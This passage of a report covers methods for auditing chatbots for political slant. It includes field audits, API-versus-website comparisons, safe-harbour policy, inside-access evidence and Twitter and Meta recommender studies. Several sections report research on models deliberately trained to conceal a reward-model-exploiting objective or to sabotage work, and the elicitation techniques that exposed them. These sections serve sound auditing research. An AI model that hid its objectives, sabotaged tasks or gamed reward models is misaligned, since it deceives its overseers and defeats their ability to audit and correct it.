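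In a later Stanford study, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) removed as much personalisation as they could by opening new accounts and switching off memory and chat history. They sent each question to the website and the API within seconds of each other. Across seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and nine standard tests, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. The researchers then added publicly circulating copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests. The average gap between the website and the API, regardless of which scored higher, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Those copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers could not confirm that the website and the API ran exactly the same model.

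None of the nine tests measures political lean. The closest is a test of social bias. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher on it than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). An API audit that ranks models by political lean could likewise get the order wrong for website users.

### Princeton's field audit of ChatGPT

The Algorithms+Elections Project measured political slant in ChatGPT's replies to people's own accounts just before the 2026 midterms. Between 31 October and 3 November, it recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first reported their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent a set of questions through their accounts and recorded the replies.

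Political scientists selected the questions. Some were about the candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news. Others were requests for advice, such as which Senate candidate a Texan should support if they care most about the cost of living. The extension submitted each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers together in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

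The repeats let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the ratings with memory on, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ the ratings with it off. The effect of memory is then

*M* = (average of the four gaps |*P*ᵢ − *T*ⱼ|) − |*T*₁ − *T*₂|

Suppose one user's ratings are 0 and −1 with memory on, and 0 and +1 with it off. The four gaps between a memory-on rating and a memory-off rating are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which average 1. The two memory-off ratings also differ by 1, so *M* is zero for this user. Comparing only the second rating in each pair would suggest that memory moved the slant by two points.

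Across participants, answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This figure does not show which way the answers moved, and it could also rise if memory merely made them more erratic. In a separate calculation, memory moved answers towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. That is better evidence of tailoring, though the statistical support is weaker (p < 0.05).

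The effect was largest for questions about news. Individual answers sometimes moved much further than the average. For example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance about one time in four if memory had no effect.

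The slant seems to come mostly from what the answers emphasise. The Algorithms+Elections Project, as quoted by Nieman Lab, found no substantial differences in tone or sources, although answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The results are preliminary, and the group says the numbers may change as it refines its methods and data.

### How much the Princeton audit can show

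People who let a research extension use their ChatGPT account in the last days of a campaign are probably not typical users. They may follow politics more closely and may have told ChatGPT more about their views, in which case the audit would overstate the effect for everyone else. Because the audit compares answers given to the same participant, it can still show that memory changed what these people saw, but it gives only a rough idea of how large the effect is across all ChatGPT users.

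The choice of judges is more questionable. One judge was made by OpenAI, whose product was under audit, and the other by a competitor. A judge's constant bias cancels out when the researchers compare answers given to the same user. But an answer that mentions the user's church or trade union may reveal that memory was on, and a judge may interpret that detail as political. AI judges can also disagree widely about the size of an effect. In Lipphardt and colleagues' moderation study, ChatGPT's website moderated 1.4 times as often as its API according to GPT-4o's ratings, and 15.6 times as often according to Claude's. Human ratings of a sample would be a better check than a third model.

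A tenth of a point on a seven-point scale is a small shift, and a single answer shifted that much is unlikely to change anyone's vote. The shift could matter more across the 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week, but the audit measured only the answers, not their influence on readers. The answers Democrats and Republicans received moved in opposite directions, so averaging all users together would cancel out much of the effect.

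Participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and the researchers ran software to remove sensitive information. These privacy safeguards are reasonable when people lend out their accounts. But participants probably hid the most personal passages, so the shared answers may understate how much ChatGPT tailored its replies.

The audit also doesn't test for ideological steering. Answers that move towards each user's own party look like adaptation, whereas a company pushing its own position would probably move the answers given to Democrats and Republicans in the same direction. The design would miss such a push. If OpenAI's system prompt told ChatGPT to favour one party, the instruction would affect all four answers to a question, and subtracting one setting from the other would remove most of its effect. An instruction aimed at voters in one state could be missed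 for the same reason, since ChatGPT may still know the user's location with memory off. To look for either kind of steering, the researchers could compare memory-off answers to the same national question over time or between states.

### Scripted accounts and donated logs

Auditors who want more control can create their own accounts with invented histories, which also means no volunteer has to expose private conversations. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, built three ChatGPT personas, two with political leanings and one neutral, to study how inferred politics, memory and custom instructions affect the answers. If two accounts differ only in their stated politics or their location, that difference probably caused any consistent difference in the answers they receive.

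Simulated users may not resemble real ones. Wang, Ho and Koyejo simulated users by adding one of three things to each API request: random past conversations, past conversations relevant to the question, or a short description of the user. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. On recommendation questions, both kinds of past conversation produced less variety than real accounts did, while the short descriptions tended to produce more. A scripted audit can therefore understate or overstate personalisation, depending on how the auditor builds the users. Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest checking simulated users against field data, and they want companies to give researchers anonymised or realistic synthetic profiles.

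Collecting answers through scripted accounts on a real website is also slow. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid triggering bot detection, and paused for two hours whenever they hit a rate limit. At that pace, the 1,570 answers needed to detect a five-point shift on a carbon tax would take about 31 hours for each condition.

Users can donate logs of their past conversations with a chatbot. These logs contain the questions people really ask, with all their follow-ups, which neither the Princeton extension nor a scripted account can supply. But a log does not show how the chatbot would have responded to the same questions from someone else. If Republicans' logs contain more conservative answers than Democrats' logs, the reason may be that Republicans asked different questions. Donors also choose what to share, and their chats may include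 details about relatives or colleagues who never agreed to take part.

Donated logs are most useful as a record of what a chatbot said in the past. Many of Grok's replies about South Africa were deleted from its account in May 2025, and if users had been adding to an archive at the time, it would have preserved some of them. An auditor could also take political questions from donated logs and have scripted accounts ask them, which would combine real users' wording with a controlled comparison.

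### Terms of use and safe harbours

Much of this work conflicts with the companies' terms of use. OpenAI's current consumer terms took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such documents. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit "automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output". Its *Business terms* forbid extracting data by any method "other than as permitted through the APIs". OpenAI thus allows automated collection through the API but not from the chatbot that most people use.

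Read literally, the consumer rule covers a browser extension that sends questions and records the replies. It doesn't seem to cover copying answers by hand, as participants did for Wang, Ho and Koyejo, but working by hand limits the size of the audit. The DSA gives researchers a separate right to some public data, though answers in private accounts may not count as public.

An auditor who breaks the terms may lose the account. Shayne Longpre, a researcher who has campaigned for better protection, said in a talk on *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that this had already happened at many companies. In an audit like Princeton's, the account belongs to a volunteer, who could lose years of personal conversations. Auditors also risk legal action, as social media companies have sued researchers who studied their platforms uninvited. According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department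 said in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges over good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy does not stop a company from suing or closing an account.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The accompanying proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024), asks companies to protect good-faith researchers from legal action (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbor). The Knight First Amendment Institute's piece of the same title explains that the protection should hold even when the research exposes the company to criticism, but that researchers must protect privacy and avoid causing harm.

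A political audit needs both parts, along with a fair way to decide what counts as good faith, because a company accused of bias has an obvious reason to call its auditor partisan. HackerOne, a firm that connects companies with outside security testers, argues in *Safe Harbor* that the company should not decide this alone. Companies need not wait for legislation to protect auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they publish explicit permission for testing and promise not to retaliate against researchers who report problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a company could also write such protection into an embedded assessor's contract, but that would not help an auditor it had refused to admit.

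Developers have been slow to adopt protections for outside testers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. IBM's own policy covers only research on security flaws (IBM, 2025), which would not normally include a political lean. In January 2026 HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that covers probing a model's behaviour and unintended outputs (HackerOne, 2026). Each organisation must opt in and still decides which of its products testers may examine. HackerOne's guide names no AI laboratory that has adopted it. As of late 2026, there was no public sign that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI had adopted a safe harbour that clearly covers audits of political slant.

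## What inside access adds to an audit

The company holds the records that could show what caused a model's ideological lean and whether anyone intended it. Some of these records can prove much more than others, and the ones companies guard most closely are not always the most useful for detecting steering.

### What each record can prove

The history of the system prompt is the most direct evidence of what caused a slant. A complete log records the wording of every change, when it took effect, and the user accounts of the people who wrote and approved it. The auditor can then rerun questions with and without the suspect line. In the May 2025 Grok case, such a log would have shown the wording and the employee's user account, but not whether a manager asked for the edit. A prompt log doesn't help when the slant comes from training. The log also has to come from the running system, unlike the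 public copy that xAI updates by hand.

Instructions to human raters show what a company asked for in post-training. A guideline telling raters to mark down one party's arguments would be strong evidence of a deliberate choice, because somebody had to write it, but it would not show that the raters followed it or that the model changed. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to correct for rater bias, points out that raters' recorded preferences determine their biases only up to a common offset. An auditor can therefore tell that one rater favours left-leaning answers more than another does, but not whether the group as a whole leans left or right.

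An auditor with the post-training data can count how many of its documents lean left or right. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* for three models with public training data, using language models to classify samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in the pre-training sets and 6.3 to 1 in one of the post-training sets, although fewer than 3% of the documents in that set leaned either way. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data and in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.88. This suggests that a model's lean can follow from its data, but it isn't evidence of steering. Most of the models already showed the pattern before post-training, and if the web leans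 one way, a sample of it will too, without anyone choosing that. To prove steering, the auditor would have to find a decision to add or drop particular sources.

Auditors can use checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at each stage of training, to find out when a lean appeared. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that one measure of bias rose from 17.8% in the pretrained model to 35.8% after the first round of post-training and 51.5% by the end. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared models before and after post-training and concluded that geopolitical bias enters during post-training. Ceron and colleagues, however, found that most policy stances were in place before post-training. These studies cover different subjects and models, so an auditor probably has to establish where a lean came from separately for each model. A lean that first appears in post-training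 is more likely to reflect the company's choices, though not necessarily intended ones.

Companies protect a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, more than anything else, yet auditors can learn little about steering from them. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Earlier work with 190,491 tweets by members of Congress had identified a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. On 84 prompts, scores along this direction spanned 1.75 units before post-training and 0.4 afterwards, and the post-trained model gave balanced answers. But nearly all of its scores fell on the Republican side, so an auditor who relied on them would have reported a rightward lean that the answers did not have.

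The partisan structure also survived post-training, so someone could still exploit it. An auditor with access to the weights can thus show that a model is capable of partisan output, but not that the company uses that capability. Internal detectors also need controls. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports that political detectors can reach 100% accuracy, but so can detectors trained on shuffled labels. When tested on a political topic left out of the training, the real detectors kept 91–100% accuracy, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

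Evaluation logs show what the company learned from the tests it ran. If those tests found a lean and the company released the model unchanged, the auditor can prove that the company knew about it, but not that anyone wanted it. An auditor should also ask for the individual test conversations, not just the scores. In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, and the evidence against the other two was lost in the averages. A human auditor who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

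Internal messages are the most direct evidence of intent, because they can show who asked for a change and why. On their own, they don't prove that the model's answers changed, since an executive may ask for a slant that the engineers never deliver. They also leave out what people say in person, and a written joke can look like an order. A convincing case that a company steered its model would combine a message requesting a change, a matching edit to the prompt or the data, and a rerun showing that the edit affected the answers.

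### The hidden-objectives experiment

All of this assumes that the auditor knows what to look for. Researchers can test whether deeper access helps an auditor who doesn't by planting a secret in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during post-training, regardless of what the user wanted. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases of these programs, such as giving recipes higher grades when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

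Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the weights and samples of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only API access and failed. One successful method was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had been trained to hide the objective only in the assistant's replies, so the messages it wrote as the user sometimes revealed it. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and found features that became active when the model was processing information about its objective.

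Only one team worked without inside access, so its failure may partly reflect skill or luck. The other three received both weights and data, so we can't tell which mattered more. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the puzzle with AI agents in place of people, and its results suggest that both mattered. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to the agents' success. A single agent solved the puzzle 13% of the time, and many agents with pooled findings solved it 42% of the time. However, Anthropic had also used this puzzle to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

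Not all the techniques that worked on Claude worked on another model. For *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same objective and to conceal it when questioned. About 1.2% of the imaginary user messages revealed something about the biases in the original model, but almost none did in the replication. One internal feature was active when the model exploited a bias, but no team repeated the auditing game, so nobody knows whether the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

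### Success rates by level of access

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) broadens the test from one model with one secret to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, using four training recipes for each behaviour. Two of the behaviours are political: a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism towards AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific laws. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right, which is a generous standard.

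| Access, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| The user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Opening words of the model's replies, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Internal adjustment intended to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the weights, but the company must accept raw text or half-written replies, which a chat window does not. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the auditing agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone, partly because it followed false leads from noisy results.

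Results for the model hostile to AI regulation were more encouraging. In one version, ordinary chat exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, and an activation oracle (a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words) raised it to 14. But two of the assisted prompting tools reached 15.

This seems to contradict the 2025 experiment, in which the team without inside access failed. One difference is that none of the AuditBench tools searched the training data, which had been very useful to the earlier agents. Another is that the AuditBench agent often failed to use its tools. For an auditor negotiating access, the two sets of results suggest that the training data and freedom in prompting are more useful than the weights alone.

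### A planted quirk is not a political lean

Even these success rates may overstate how well auditors would do in practice. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training the model on narrow material, which can leave unusually clear traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks of about equal strength, such as a preference for Italian food. When they blended a quirk into the model's normal post-training, tools that read its internals often had less success. A company that slanted its rater guidelines would produce a bias more like these blended quirks. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases about patients' gender, age and race in medical models, and also found that the training method affected how well an auditor recovered the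 bias.

Auditors also report quirks in models that have none. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor examined models with and without quirks, not knowing which were which. When the prompt forbade a model to deny having goals, the auditor rarely concluded that a model without a quirk had none, and usually named a vague, benign-sounding goal instead. The risk of a false finding is greater in political audits, because an auditor looking for a lean will find one in almost any model.

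A political lean differs from a planted quirk in more basic ways. The researcher who plants a quirk knows the right answer, while a lean is a matter of degree and depends on the baseline. In an auditing game, whoever finds the behaviour also knows that someone planted it, but a real lean may have arisen without anyone intending it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) states that it is unclear whether the gains from interpretability tools in such games carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

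Censored Chinese models are a more realistic test, because their developers trained them to avoid certain political subjects. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked 90 questions of two Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give true ones. The most reliable ways to get the truth were to let the model continue plain text outside the chat format, to show it examples of truthful answers, and to retrain it on unrelated honesty data. None removed every falsehood. The developer publishes the weights, so outsiders could do all this without permission. But these methods recover facts that the model has learned to suppress, whereas a slanted answer about a carbon tax may contain no false statement and conceal no fact.

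### Matching the audited model to the public one

Inside evidence concerns only the model that the auditor examined. A company could show auditors a different system from the one it serves to the public. The auditor therefore has to verify that the two are the same, and the methods for doing so vary widely in cost and in how much trust they require.

The cheapest way to check that the copy inside the company matches the public chatbot is to compare their answers. The auditor gives both the same prompts and tests whether the answers differ by more than chance, much as Kröger and Barkett compared early and late answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated several such tests. Some use only the text, and others use the probabilities the model assigned to each word, if the company discloses them.

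Honest companies also change settings such as temperature, which can set off false alarms. To avoid these, *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, ignores shifts that affect all the answers and looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the claimed model. It can detect a provider that sends a small share of requests to a cheaper model. Its tolerance is a drawback in an audit of steering. It treats the default system prompt as a legitimate variation, so a pass would suggest that the right model is running but would not rule out instructions that steer its answers.

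With each release, the company can log hashes of the system prompt and filters as well as the weights. A hash is a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. If the hashes of the files the auditor examined match those logged for the public service, the files are the same. But the auditor still relies on the company for the log. With trusted hardware, which Cai and colleagues discuss, the chip would certify what it ran, so the auditor would rely on the chip's security instead.

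A cryptographic proof requires no trust in the company or the chip. The company publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights, and supplies a proof that those weights produced a given reply to a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. Until recently, these proofs were extremely slow to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of one) on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a proof for a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model that took 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, or about 0.02 seconds per token.

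Proving an answer still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing its text, and costs 6.4 cents. At that price, proving every message would be expensive, but proving the 1,570 answers needed to detect a five-point shift would cost about $100. The obstacle is that Sable's proofs leak information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model. The company would also have to serve a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. The most likely next token in that version differs from the original's about 14% of the time.

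Other systems make different compromises:

- Anthropic's FlashProve, as Solberg describes it, hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof checks only one token.
- Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, aims to cover the provider's hidden prompt without disclosing it, which would be especially valuable in an audit of steering. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of computing on a graphics card.
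- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older system on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its proofs are larger and include some of the weights.
- *zkLLMPoT* (2026) works on proofs about training, which could eventually tie a model to its data. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the part of the computation it covers took 131 seconds to prove for a 512-token test.

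None of these proofs shows whether a model or a prompt is slanted. The auditor still has to test that separately.

### Protecting secrets during an audit

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see, because weights are valuable enough to steal and internal records contain trade secrets and personal data. The most familiar solution is a secure room. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes "clean rooms", with no outside network and no export of data, for auditors who handle weights and test logs. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would keep both weights and interpretability work in isolated enclaves, each in a single facility, that run only authorised software.

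An auditor in a secure room with no network can study the weights closely but can't take the raw evidence away for a critic to check. The auditor also can't question the public chatbot from inside the room, so comparing it with the internal copy requires permission to take the internal copy's answers out. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a lighter alternative, lending auditors monitored company devices, but the monitoring may let the company see which files interest them.

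Alternatively, the records can stay where they are while the auditor runs queries on the company's machines. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes tools for this from OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. A secure enclave, a protected area of a chip, can hide the auditor's prompts from the company, so the company cannot train its model to do well on them.

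The auditor gets results but does not browse the records, so may miss a revealing remark that no query was designed to find. OpenMined was still developing ways to keep the auditor's code private, and it described verifying which model is being audited as a possible future addition. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, as of January 2026 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried OpenMined's software with secure enclaves only on small systems outside production.

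Staged access limits exposure by opening records in steps. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels, from questions and answers with minimal background to full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. An auditor at a lower level can't know what the next level would reveal, and may never reach it if the company controls when it opens. These levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, while an audit of steering should start with prompt logs, rater instructions and the messages about them, and ask for weights later if at all. A federal memo that advises American agencies against demanding weights therefore limits their audits of steering less than it might seem.

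Companies can also divide access by role. The internal-audit proposal gives policies and personnel records to generalists, and weights and test logs to technical evaluators. This is sensible security, but to prove steering, auditors must connect what someone asked for with what changed in the model, so at least one auditor needs access to both kinds of evidence.

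## What audits of recommender systems have shown

Researchers studying recommender systems ran into problems of access and independence years before anyone audited a chatbot. On social media, these systems choose which posts each user sees and in what order, so they can favour one side of politics without changing a word of any post. Auditors can compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Chatbots have no equivalent baseline. The chronological feed is not politically neutral, since it depends on whom people follow and who posts most, but it shows what users would get if the company ranked nothing.

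### Twitter's study of its own feed

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline by machine learning in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users worldwide on the chronological version. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. It followed the posts of 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries from April to mid-August 2020. Several of the researchers worked for Twitter, and Hardt was a paid consultant.

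For any set of posts, let *r*₁ be the share of the ranked group that encountered at least one of them, and *r*₀ the same share of the control group. The amplification is then

*a* = *r*₁ / *r*₀ − 1

An amplification of 0 means that ranking made no difference to the posts' reach, and 100% means that ranking doubled it.

Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties. In the United States, Japan, Britain, France, Spain and Canada, the largest mainstream right-wing party gained significantly more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to what many people believed about the site.

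When the researchers looked at politicians one at a time, however, they found no association between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party can share an audience. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and on the chronological timeline both politicians in a party reach the same 10 users. Ranking then doubles every politician's reach to 20. If the first party's politicians still share an audience, the party reaches 20 users and its amplification is 100%. If the second party's politicians now reach separate groups of 20 users, the party reaches 40 and its amplification is 300%. The ranking would look unbiased to someone comparing individual politicians but heavily biased to someone comparing how many people hear from each party.

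Huszár and colleagues also measured the reach of American news articles, and the result again depended on the measure they chose. With AllSides' political ratings of news outlets, the ranked timeline amplified the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. With Ad Fontes' ratings, it amplified the partisan left noticeably less than the other categories, which differed little from one another, though neutral outlets gained less than most.

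The comparison between the two timelines was imperfect. People in the control group still saw posts that users of the ranked timeline had shared, which probably made the measured effects smaller than the real ones. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking over the years, so the ranking under study kept changing.

Even with the company's data, the researchers could not say why the right gained more. They suggested that parties might use Twitter differently, but left the cause to later work. The study is therefore good evidence that the ranking had a political lean, but it gives no evidence that anyone at Twitter wanted one. The study also depended on Twitter's willingness. The company published a result that invited criticism, but outsiders could not have created the control group or made the company publish.

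### The Meta election studies

In 2020, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics design experiments on its users during the US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose 15 more researchers. The outside researchers took no money from Meta. According to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), the lead academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, and Meta could not block any result from publication.

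Four of the studies changed what people saw, or removed them from the platform:

| Change | Participants | Effect on use or exposure | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed for three months | More than 20,000 on each platform | Less time on both platforms, more political and untrustworthy content | No significant change in polarization |
| No reshared posts | Drawn from 193,880 consenting Facebook users | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | No significant change in polarization |
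| About a third less content from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Less uncivil content, slightly more from the other side | No measurable change on eight measures |
| Account switched off for six weeks | 19,857 on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram | Less political participation, mainly online | A possible drop in support for Trump that missed the planned significance threshold |

The third experiment tested the effect of echo chambers on political attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues found that the median American user got 50.4% of their Facebook content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups and 14.7% from sources on the other side. For three months they ranked like-minded content lower in the treatment group's feeds, which reduced its share to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Attitudes such as dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief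 in false claims did not measurably change. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

The first experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* by Guess and colleagues (2023), had a similar outcome. Switching people to a chronological Facebook feed raised the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources by over two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. Their political attitudes and knowledge stayed about the same. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, notes that they spent less time on Facebook and used some of that time for TikTok and YouTube, which have their own rankings.

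These null results don't show that ranking has no political effect. In a joint statement in UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months might be too short, the platforms might already have had their effect over many years, or people might get most of their politics elsewhere. As at Twitter, the participants' friends kept their ranked feeds. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials rest on assumptions that social media easily violates when the question is about society as a whole. For example, if ranking rewards politicians for angrier posts, everyone sees angrier posts, and a comparison between two groups of users will miss the change.

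### The feed that changed during the experiment

The most serious criticism concerned the control group. The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit misinformation about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that these changes altered the control group's feed and that the published study had not reported them.

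Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from early November 2020 to early March 2021. The original study had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Readers could credit Facebook's ordinary ranking with all of this protection from misinformation, but part of it came from an emergency measure that Meta later withdrew.

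A rough calculation suggests that correcting for the emergency changes could shrink the reduction in untrustworthy content from 41% to 22%. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 59. If the emergency changes had cut that number by 24% for the whole experiment, the ranked feed would have contained about 78 without them (59 / 0.76). The changes covered little more than half of the experiment, which would make the correction smaller, but a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of their effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Ranking probably still reduced untrustworthy content, but the size of the reduction is in doubt.

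Meta replied that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The original researchers said they had always compared against the feed in use at the time and that their overall conclusions stood. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor and the project's appointed independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

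The study could therefore mislead people without anyone hiding anything. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but the company could change the system under study and had no duty to log the changes. Bagchi and colleagues add that a platform could exploit this freedom by improving its ranking while it knows that researchers are watching, though they do not accuse Meta of doing so. An unannounced edit to a chatbot's system prompt could spoil an audit in the same way.

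### "Independence by permission"

Wagner spent more than 500 hours observing the project's meetings and interviewed its members. He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not want others to copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". He published this verdict in *Science* and discussed it in an interview for Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*).

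The academics controlled the analysis and the wording, as Meta had promised, but they never held the raw data on individual users. They wrote and checked code, then watched Meta's staff run it on a shared screen. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the academics invent new kinds of feed to test. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claims "full operational and intellectual independence" for the outside researchers, which is hard to reconcile with those limits.

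Some of Meta's influence came from what only its staff knew. Former employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One outside academic asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood the answer to be no. After the journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the academic's team could have used network data, and that another team on the project was doing so. Wagner could not tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding. An auditor inside an AI company could have the same problem, because it is hard to ask for a log without knowing it exists.

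Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they told Wagner that these studies were the least likely to find large effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the advice was reasonable. But the first headlines were largely about how little Facebook mattered. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that the platforms' key features alone did not cause harmful polarization. Wagner thought Clegg had gone beyond the findings, and *Science* objected too. A contract that protects researchers' right to publish doesn't stop the company from announcing its own interpretation to a much larger audience.

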